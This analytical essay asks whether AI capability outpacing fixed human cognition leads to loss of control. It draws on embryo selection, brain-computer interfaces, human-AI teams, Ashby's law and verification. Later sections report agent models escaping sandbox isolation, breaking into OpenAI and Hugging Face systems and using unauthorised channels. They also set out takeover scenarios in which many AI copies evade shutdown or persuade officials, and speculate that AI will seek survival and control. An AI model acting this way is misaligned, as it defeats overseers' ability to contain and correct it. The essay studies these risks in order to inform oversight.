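
In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that embryo selection would add about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores of the time, close to the first cell of the table. That is slightly less than the Flynn effect added in a decade without genetic change. Better genetic scores would increase the gain, but couples rarely have a hundred embryos to choose from.

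A gain in children would also take decades to spread through the population. If every newborn from next year gained three points, the average for the adult workforce would not rise for 20 years. After 30 years, 10 of the 45 one-year age groups between 20 and 64 would have the gain, so the average worker would be up by about two-thirds of a point. The full three points would take about 65 years.

Gene editing could in principle achieve more than selection, since it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and nobody has shown how to change hundreds of them safely in one embryo. Gene therapy for adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up, but Kurzweil's objection that DNA-based brains are slow would still apply.

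### Connecting the brain to a computer

Hawking's other remedy, a direct link between brain and computer, avoids the 20-year delay, but it might transmit thoughts faster without helping people think faster.

Zheng and Meister predict that a healthy person with a Neuralink implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone. Speedcubing gives a rough idea of how much time bypassing the body might save. If competitors could solve the cube the instant they had memorised it, they would take 5.5 seconds instead of 12.8. That would make them 2.3 times as fast, a one-off gain of little more than a doubling. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit of about 10 bits a second.

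Jiang is less categorical, because the existing measurements come from people who act through their bodies and so can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. He expects better interfaces to bring real gains, but with strongly diminishing returns. A word may be active in the brain because a person is about to say it or because she has just decided not to, so the more such activity an implant can read, the more she has to select and confirm before any of it counts as her message.

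Sending information into the brain is hard for a different reason. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and habits of correcting errors, so copying the activity of her cortex into another person wouldn't make that person a pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge might be easier to transfer.

Brain-computer interfaces so far help patients more than they would help anyone else. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, faster than the average typist in a large Finnish study (51 words) but much slower than ordinary talking. Another implant decodes imagined handwriting at about 1.5 bits a second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users of a commercial brain-computer interface reached 0.3 to 0.5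 bits a second at pointing tasks, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

Kurzweil had a more ambitious link in mind, in which swarms of tiny robots in the brain would add trillions of new connections and join the brain to artificial forms of thought. People would then merge with machines instead of merely talking to them faster. He thought even this would keep people level with machines only for a time, and a simple calculation shows why. If the biological and artificial parts of a merged mind start out equal, and the artificial part doubles every 18 months, the biological share after n doublings is 1 ÷ (1 + 2ⁿ). It falls to 0.1% after 15 years and 0.001% after 25, which matches the "99.999…% nonbiological" brain that Kurzweil expected in the end.

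The biological part of a merged mind could do a small share of the computation and still make a large share of the decisions, just as a driver supplies almost none of the energy that moves her car but chooses where it goes. Kurzweil's arithmetic doesn't show whether the biological part would have that kind of control.

### People with tools

People can benefit from machines without a brain implant. Somebody with a calculator multiplies as well as the calculator does. If a person can hand a task to a machine and use the result, the two together perform at least as well as the machine alone, and they improve whenever it does. For such tasks, the premise that human cognition stays fixed is false, and no gap opens between the machine and a person who uses it.

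*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, bases its view of AI partly on this point, arguing that human power has come more from tools than from raw intelligence. Opponents can accept this history and reply that earlier tools left most of the thinking to people. As machines take over more of the thinking, people add less to the joint result, and their contributions can even make it worse.

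Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and her mistakes are independent of the machine's. When only one of them is right, the pair's result depends on which diagnosis she accepts. Otherwise her choice makes no difference, because both are right or both are wrong.

| Machine alone | Pair, if she always believes the right one | Pair, if she does so 75% of the time | How often she must choose correctly to beat the better partner |
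| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 94% | 84.5% | 63% |
| 90% | 98% | 91.5% | 69% |
| 95% | 99% | 93.3% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 96% |

Her own diagnostic skill is the same in every row. When the machine is mediocre, even imperfect judgement makes the pair more accurate than either alone. Once the machine reaches 95%, the same judgement makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone. At 99%, perfect judgement adds less than one percentage point, and she needs to be right about nearly every disagreement to add anything.

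Experiments with earlier systems found much the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to gain when people were the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. It also lost ground on decisions but did better at creating content, such as text. Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date, but which partner is stronger should matter more as machines improve.

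People may also fail to benefit from what a machine knows. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The language models, tested alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever methods they would normally use at home. Those models are old too, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that users omit. But the result shows that people using a tool don't always perform as well as the tool does alone.

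Users are also poor judges of how much they gain from AI. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the developers' misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026, which was also their own estimate.

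### Losing skill through reliance on AI

If people stop practising what machines do for them, their unaided ability may fall. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The study covered only examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before the AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

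Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients, compared with 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

An effect of that size within months would be alarming, but the study was observational and had no comparable group of doctors working without AI over the same period. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so fatigue or differences between the patients could account for some of the fall. The result justifies a randomised trial more than a firm conclusion. It also doesn't show whether the doctors became less able to see adenomas or just paid less attention, and the remedy would depend on which happened.

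Studies of students and office workers suggest the same, but their evidence is weaker. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) summarises two from 2025. Gerlich found that, among 666 participants, heavy users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but this could equally mean that weaker critical thinkers use AI more. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used a language model showed less engagement, and when they later wrote without it, they did worse than people who had never used one, but only 18 people took part in that later session. As Eliav acknowledges, no study has tracked the same people's abilities over several years of using AI.

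Eliav suggests that this could become a loop in which, as AI improves, people are tempted to hand over easier tasks, practise less, lose skill, and hand over still more. His example is asking an assistant to write a two-sentence reply declining a meeting. The loop is plausible and testable. If it is real, the growth and fixity premises are linked, because progress in machines would lower people's unaided ability.

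The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is better known for a chart of two curves that cross in 2022. One shows the context windows of language models, the most text a model can accept at once, measured in tokens. The other shows Eliav's "effective context span" for people, which falls from 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026. He calculates that models' context windows in 2026 are up to 1,111 times the human span.

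The human curve doesn't measure what people are capable of. Eliav multiplies the seconds a person spends reading one document by 5.28 tokens a second and by a factor for how well she absorbs it:

2004: 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0 ≈ 16,000

2026: 284 × 5.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1,800

Eliav estimated the reading times and assumed the absorption factors. The underlying data come from Gloria Mark and colleagues, who measured how long office workers look at one screen before switching. That time fell from 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 in 2016, then stayed level until the data ended in 2020. Mark interpreted the plateau as a new equilibrium. If reading time had stayed at Eliav's value for about 2020 (600 seconds) and absorption at his value for 2004 (2.0), the human figure for 2026 would be about 6,300 tokens, three and a half times the figure he gives.

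Eliav also compares a machine's maximum with a person's average, as he admits. A person can read a 90,000-word novel in a little over six hours and remember the plot. At his conversion rate, that novel is about 120,000 tokens, which falls within the range he gives for the length of text that leading models can use reliably (100,000 to 200,000 tokens). This shows that much of the gap comes from comparing what people usually do with the most a machine can do, though it doesn't prove that the two are equal, since readers don't remember a novel word for word.

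The machine curve is also wrong. Growth from 512 tokens to 2 million in nine years is nearly 12 doublings, or one every nine months. Eliav gives a doubling time of 14 months, and his fitted formula predicts only about 104,000 tokens for 2026, a nineteenth of the value on his chart. Context windows have clearly grown very fast, but the preprint is poor evidence that human cognition has declined.

### Institutions, and which meaning makes the premise true

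A single brain can follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the paradox would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and an organisation of a thousand people can do roughly that. Its members can also rely on each other's knowledge. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses the word "elm" correctly, because someone else in the community can tell the two apart.

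Institutional cognition has grown, sometimes exponentially. The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. Thorstad used this rise to show that ideas get harder to find, but it also shows that institutions can increase the thinking they devote to one problem. METR's slowest estimate for the time horizon of AI models is a doubling every seven months. The two quantities have different units, so comparing their growth rates doesn't show which side is ahead, but institutions would have to expand far faster than the chip industry did to match that percentage growth.

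Each added person also contributes less when the group has to agree. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and they have to communicate through speech or reading, at a few dozen bits a second. A large organisation can investigate many problems at once, but it can't finish one long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster. It can, however, protect skills that individuals would neglect, for instance by requiring doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI.

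The premise that human cognition stays fixed is therefore close to true for the unaided brain over the next few decades. Education and environment may raise or lower its performance by a few points a decade, genetic changes would arrive too late, and brain links may add little speed. The premise is false for people with tools and for institutions, but a defender can still make the weaker claim that the abilities of both grow more slowly than those of machines. Slower growth would be enough to widen the gap wherever people have to contribute something of their own.

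People's own cognitive limits hardly matter on tasks they can safely hand over to machines. But a person who must decide for herself whether to trust a machine's work can't hand over that decision without trusting another machine, so the decision depends on unaided human cognition, which improves slowly.

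## How capability differs from power and control

A person who cannot judge a machine's work may still be able to switch the machine off. Falling behind a machine in capability is different from losing control of it, so anyone making the argument from divergence has to explain why the first would lead to the second.

Power is the ability to change things in the world, and it requires access, resources and cooperation as well as capability. Control, as defined at the start, has to last. An operator who loses contact with a machine for a day and then shuts it down has had a lapse of control, which is less serious than losing it permanently.

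Suppose a hospital uses the same language model in three places. On an isolated computer, it answers test questions about prescriptions. In the pharmacy, it suggests doses for a pharmacist to accept or reject. On the wards, it orders drugs directly. Its capability is the same everywhere, but it has almost no power on the isolated computer and a good deal on the wards. In the pharmacy, its power depends on how often the pharmacist overrules it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system that only produces text gains influence when people rely on its recommendations. Restrictions can reduce power without reducing capability. With read-only access to patient records, for example, the model can't alter them directly, however capable it is.

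Power doesn't require much capability either. A program that opens a dam's gates may consist of a few simple rules, yet it can flood a valley.

Experts who agree about capability can still disagree about control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that both expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, perhaps within a few years. One camp expects the first country or company to build it to dominate all the others. The other expects humanity to lose control of it and either die out or permanently lose its influence. They disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could control it, and a forecast of capability alone can't settle that.

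### Chess engines and hired experts

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess engines have since pulled far ahead of every human player without threatening anyone's authority. Players use them to prepare for tournaments, organisers ban them during games, and anyone can close the program. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who teams up with an engine can hardly do better than play its moves. But a player who can't improve on the engine's moves can still control it, because she decides when it runs and what to do with its suggestions.

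If the matching premise is about capability at any single task, chess is a counterexample. A defender could avoid it by restricting the premise to systems that outperform people at most important tasks. But the growth premise would then have to cover most important tasks too, and machines have so far improved faster at work that a computer can check than at work that needs judgement.

People direct others who are more capable than they are. A hospital board oversees surgeons whose operations none of its members could perform, and presidents give orders to physicists. Boards and presidents can't check every technical decision, so they control budgets, dismiss people, ask rival experts for second opinions and, if necessary, go to court. Most experts also want roughly what their employers want, or at least want to keep their jobs.

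Such arrangements sometimes fail. In 751, Pepin the Short deposed the Frankish king he officially served. His main advantage was his position rather than his intellect. As mayor of the palace he already ran the kingdom, which gave him access and resources, and he had the cooperation of leading nobles and the pope.

Chess engines and hired experts lack some or all of four things that would make a more capable system dangerous to control.

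| Source of danger | Chess engine | Expert working for a board | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad ability | Chess only | Usually one profession | Likely |
| Conflicting aims | None outside the game | Some, usually limited | Uncertain |
| Access to the world | Almost none | What the job requires | Likely to grow, but people can restrict it |
| Freedom from other checks | None | Little | Uncertain |

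The narrowness of AI systems is unlikely to protect people for long, because customers pay for general systems and developers are already building them. Some abilities may lag behind others for years, but even a narrow system can do great harm if it is connected to something important.

It is harder to predict whether advanced AI would have conflicting aims. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action would help with almost any task, so a system might seek them without being hostile to people. Researchers have shown that in some models of decision-making, the best strategies tend to keep options open or gain power. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions, this doesn't show that trained systems will follow such strategies. Developers might even build systems with fewer conflicting aims than a human employee, who wants money, status and time off.

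People have little reason to give a chess engine access to anything. They do have a reason to give an AI agent access, because it is useful for running code, buying things and sending messages. They can still limit what the agent may do, but this only helps if the limits hold.

An expert who defies her board can be opposed by other experts who are as able as she is, and she still needs sleep and can be imprisoned. If AI systems surpassed everyone, only other AI systems could match them, and those might have the same faults, especially if they were copies of one model. A weaker overseer might fail or succeed for formal reasons, but boards and experts offer little evidence about very large differences in ability because board members and experts are all human.

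### Gorillas and babies

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people's position with that of gorillas. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

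The comparison shows that a species can lose its independence without having an enemy. Farmers can clear a forest without any hostility toward the gorillas in it. Losing control doesn't always lead to extinction, either. The number of mountain gorillas has risen to more than a thousand because people protect them, but the gorillas have no control over whether that protection continues.

However, people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to release them, and gorillas did none of this with humans. The history of the two species also suggests that intelligence alone isn't enough for power. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they posed little danger to gorillas as a species. The danger came with farms, roads, guns and a much larger human population. Defenders of the comparison can reply that humans needed intelligence to develop these things,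 and that machines could start with the technology people already have. Intelligence may therefore be necessary for this kind of power, but how quickly it leads to power depends on what else is available.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes the same inference and asks for an example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, the interviewer can't think of one. Hinton considers Covid but rules it out because the virus makes no decisions and is "not in charge". The only example he accepts is a baby controlling its mother.

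He could reasonably exclude hospital boards, because people differ little in intelligence compared with the gap he has in mind, and chess engines, because they are good at only one thing. But the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few cases have involved a very large gap in general intelligence, and in none of them did the less intelligent side design the other.

A baby also controls its mother only in a loose sense. It cries and she comes, but it can't decide where the family lives, recognise that she is making a mistake or choose another mother. Its influence depends on her caring about it, whereas an indifferent adult could leave the room. Because the baby lacks control, the pair is not an exception to the matching premise as defined here. The example does show that the weaker party can do well without control if the stronger one has the right motives.

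Hinton bases a proposal on this difference. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it. He expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, but thinks a system that cared about people would still protect them. He believes most such systems would keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. That may not be enough if a single powerful system without the instinct could do great harm.

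Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He also said evolution helped form the bond between mother and baby. Mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants, whereas developers would have to produce the same concern in AI through training. A contributor to *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* thinks the goal may not be terrible but that people are very far from being able to achieve it precisely. The proposal also changes what people are aiming for, since even a well-treated baby is not in control.

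### Where human power comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the gorilla comparison's assumption that species and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and point out that modern people have far more of it than their distant ancestors, despite few biological differences. The added power comes from knowledge, tools, technology and the organisations that use them.

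Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, capability could lead to loss of control in two steps: capable systems gain power, and powerful systems then act against people's interests. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

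*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A system that designs drugs twice as well still has to wait for the results of clinical trials. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because every stage of testing on real roads had to be safe. An organisation is also unlikely to trust a system with an important decision before it has performed well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

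Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of control that come mostly from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitors can watch for unusual behaviour. Automatic circuit breakers can stop the system when it crosses a safety threshold. Engineers can give it only the access it needs and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see little role for human approval of every action, because the person would either approve actions without proper scrutiny or lose out to a faster, less careful competitor. They expect market pressure and regulation to reward good control, and cite the self-driving company Cruise, which fell behind its rival Waymo after losing its licence. They leave out military AI, where market pressure and regulation may not work in the same way.

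The most detailed published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the most aggressive users of AI, rather than cautious hospitals and courts, determine how quickly it is adopted. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through the institutions they worked for. AI companies face little regulation and use their newest models immediately. The group also mentions a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after a hasty update. Its owners were able to take it offline briefly and then restore it, so the episode is stronger evidence of haste than of lost control.

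AI Futures Project's best objection is that a superintelligence could also overcome some of the external limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Laws, permissions and budgets lie outside the system, but the people who maintain them can change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise tests that only ask people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, since many people donate willingly. Even if their prediction is right, the limits could still weaken, because an official who gives a useful system wider access may believe she is serving her own interests.

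The reply accepts that controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable while AI is close to the human level. It explains why they might later fail by comparing ordinary criminals with Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password is usually enough against criminals but useless against an opponent with a state's resources, which is why intelligence agencies also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. By this analogy, people can't rely only on restricting a superintelligence and also have to avoid making it hostile.

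Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders would have AI too, and that developers can examine a system's internal workings, which they can seldom do with a human spy. They also think control is much easier if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. AI Futures Project agrees that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed relatively weak and did little on its own, so much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor count any improvement in AI as an improvement in people with AI, but people gain from better AI only if they know when to defer to it, as the example of the doctor with a diagnostic machine showed. AI Futures Project gives good reasons to doubt that progress stops at the human level, comparing that assumption to guessing the speed of light from the fastest sprinter. But its argument doesn't rule out a lower ceiling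 on the abilities needed to escape control.

### Losing control of systems that are not superior

People can lose control of a program that has no intelligence. In 1988, a student released a small program, the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of them. Administrators worked out how to remove it within days.

A more recent failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI models acting as agents, with reduced safeguards. The main one was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.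 OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them.

These models were good at breaking into computers, but nothing suggests they were better than people overall. Months later, METR still found in its tests that newer models were worse than people at tasks that need judgement. The incident supports the claim in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control can be inadequate even if AI hasn't surpassed people in every field.

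Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" for failures that are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the public account comes from OpenAI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the incident.

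By the definition above, this was a lapse of control, because people later traced the attack to OpenAI's models and could still stop them. But it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks are realised when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, because these models did harm during internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and that better ordinary security might have prevented the attack.

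Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes a more ambitious argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks what would happen if AI systems only matched people but there were very many of them. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a developer who has just trained a model can use the same computers to run a great many copies:

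copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

If training took 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, the developer could use the same amount of computation to run about 320 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and it is in line with Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies. He thought that if so many systems worked together against people, they could make money, recruit human helpers and set up computers that nobody could safely switch off, even if none of them was cleverer than a capable person.

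The number of copies depends heavily on training compute. If each copy takes the same compute to run, the 5 × 10²⁶ calculations used to train Grok 4 would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take nearly five years to reach 10³⁰ calculations.

Being numerous doesn't give the systems a common purpose, though. Karnofsky assumes in this essay that they aim to defeat people, because he wants to know whether they could. Copies of one model may behave alike, but they work for different users on different tasks. The agents in the July incident communicated through channels they weren't authorised to use, so some coordination is possible without permission. But that took far less coordination than millions of copies would need to pursue a shared plan for months. The copies would also need data centres, which people own and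 can disconnect unless something prevents it.

If Karnofsky is right that large numbers can make up for a lack of individual superiority, people could lose control before machines pass the limit in the matching premise, and slower capability growth would not remove the danger. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to safety, since people can stay in control as it widens if their safeguards have enough margin, and it may already be too large even if it stops growing.

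### The extra premises

A defender of the argument needs at least four more premises to show that divergence would lead to a lasting loss of control through a conflict between people and machines.

1. Machines outperform people at the tasks on which control depends, such as hiding a fault or planning around opposition, or there are enough machines to make up for any shortfall.
2. Some of these systems persistently act against what people want from them.
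3. They obtain enough access, resources and cooperation to turn their capability into power.
4. Other checks fail, including institutions and rival AI systems, and people can't restore control afterwards.

People might also lose control without a conflict, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the second premise, but it requires some reason why people couldn't reverse the process.

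The growth and fixity premises directly support only the first item on the list, and only if the growth extends to the right tasks. They may support others indirectly, since people have more reason to give access to a more useful system. This possible dependence also makes it hard to calculate an overall probability. If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6% if they were independent and 50% if they always held or failed together.

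## Whether a controller must match what it controls

Defenders of the matching premise need to explain why people can't control a system far more capable than they are. They usually cite examples such as the gorillas, but they could also cite a theorem, the law of requisite variety. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities, and his law sets a minimum number of different responses that a controller needs.

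### Ashby's law

Imagine a dial with 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The pointer starts at 0, and a disturbance may move it to any position. The controller sees where it has gone and presses one of four buttons, which turn it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 steps. If the pointer is at 7, she can turn it back by 4 and leave it at 3. If she always chooses the button that leaves the lowest number, the pointer will end at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

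She can't get below four final positions. Each button brings only one of the 16 positions to any given final position, so four buttons can bring at most four of them to the same place. Sixteen disturbances therefore leave at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 outcomes. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Sixteen possibilities are 4 bits of variety and four are 2 bits, so at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits remain, which is again four outcomes.

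The law applies only if no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. When that condition holds, no invention can overcome the law, because it follows from counting. But the law sets only a minimum number of responses, and a controller with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones. If the pointer could move only to 0, 1, 2 or 3, the controller would have as many buttons as there were disturbances, but she still couldn't always return it to 0, because her buttons move it in steps of four.

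Now suppose that the number of possible disturbances doubles every year while the controller keeps her four responses.

| Years | Possible disturbances | Fewest outcomes | Remaining variety | Largest share she can bring to one chosen outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 bits | 25% |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 bits | 6.3% |
| 5 | 512 | 128 | 7 bits | 0.8% |
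| 10 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 12 bits | 0.02% |

The uncontrolled remainder also doubles every year. To hold it at four outcomes, the controller would have to double her number of possible responses every year as well. This is the best formal support for the matching premise, because it derives a fixed controller's failure from growth alone.

Writers sometimes state the law without its condition. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states as a theorem that complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. Replacing "variety" with "capability" turns this into the matching premise, but the two words mean different things.

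### Why variety is not capability

A chess beginner has as many legal moves to choose from as a far stronger engine. A program that prints a hundred random digits has much more variety than either and no intelligence. Ashby similarly argued that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because they tend to produce more kinds of disturbance, and that size by itself doesn't matter.

The law's condition also excludes the simplest safeguard, an off switch. Suppose the dial has a fifth button that returns the pointer to 0 from anywhere. That one response would handle 16 disturbances or 16 million. Ashby set aside tables with repeated outcomes because they could make the controller's game too easy, but an off switch produces just such a repeated outcome. It leaves an isolated computer off, whatever the computer was doing before. The switch works only while people can reach it and accept the result,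 which might not be true of a system that runs a hospital's wards.

Even without such a button, the controller of the original dial could remove the remaining variety in several ways.

| Change to the dial | Disturbances | Responses | Blocked passively | Least variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| A ratchet lets disturbances move the pointer only in jumps of four | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
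| Grooves make the pointer settle at 0, 4, 8 or 12 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| A second person has buttons for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |

Restricting what an AI system may do works like the ratchet. The grooves are an example of what *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page, calls buffering. Its version of the formula subtracts an extra term for this. A hospital gets the same benefit from keeping a model on an isolated computer, because patients receive the same drugs whatever the model writes. In the last row, two people with four buttons each can produce 16 combinations, so adding staff or tools can multiply the available responses.

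The controller could also leave the dial alone if positions 0 to 3 were all harmless. Ashby counts regulation as successful when every outcome falls within an acceptable set, such as temperatures between 36 and 37°C for a water bath. People seldom need a machine to do exactly one thing. A pharmacist who checks a model's suggested doses, for example, doesn't have to control how it words them.

The variety of the disturbances may also be smaller than it looks. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can send him only 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what full control seems to require. But soldiers in a division mostly move together, so a few numbers may describe nearly everything the general needs to know. Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint. He thought that a regulator who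 could neither increase his capacity nor lower his standards could only hope to find one.

Tools can greatly increase a person's capacity. Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of design decisions, the owner gets about 36 times as much regulation in a year as he put into the design. Under the law, he can't do this directly, but he can build something that draws the rest of its information from elsewhere, in this case from the water. Ashby then asked whether people could use this method to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

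A thermostat is easy to trust because it can do so little. If the tool is itself an advanced AI system, its owner has to know that it regulates towards his target, so he must also control the tool.

A better reply in defense of the matching premise is that intelligence affects which disturbances occur. Suppose only position 0 on the original dial is acceptable. The controller can reach it from 0, 4, 8 and 12, so she succeeds a quarter of the time if disturbances are random. An opponent who knows her buttons will always choose one of the other 12 positions, and she will always fail. Greater capability can therefore turn possible failure into certain failure without adding any variety. This matters only where some disturbance has no adequate response, so it is a reason to restrict a capable system, if people can, until every disturbance it can cause has an adequate response.

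### Finding an answer and checking it

The controller of the dial can see where the pointer is, but a person who receives a long computer program or an investment plan from an AI system has to work out whether anything needs correcting. If checking were as hard as doing the work, the matching premise would be nearly true for such tasks, but for some tasks checking is much easier.

The obvious way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The 24th division, by 89, is the first to leave no remainder. But someone who is told that the answer is 89 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. The difference between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to factor a typical product of two 300-digit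 primes, while a laptop can check a proposed answer almost instantly.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

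A person can supervise a system that is far better than she is at factoring numbers, because she can check its answer by multiplying the factors. That multiplication gets no harder if the system becomes a thousand times faster, so on this task the gap between her and the system can widen indefinitely without weakening her ability to judge the result.

Many important claims don't come with a short proof of this kind. A programmer can show that a program has a fault by giving an input that makes it fail, but can't show with any single input that the program has no faults. A strong Go player can't prove that a move is best by pointing at the board. The person checking such a claim may have to ask questions.

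### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited abilities tests a claim by questioning a much stronger prover whom she doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the pens are the same colour, he can only guess. He has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row, and about one in a million of doing so 20 times in a row.

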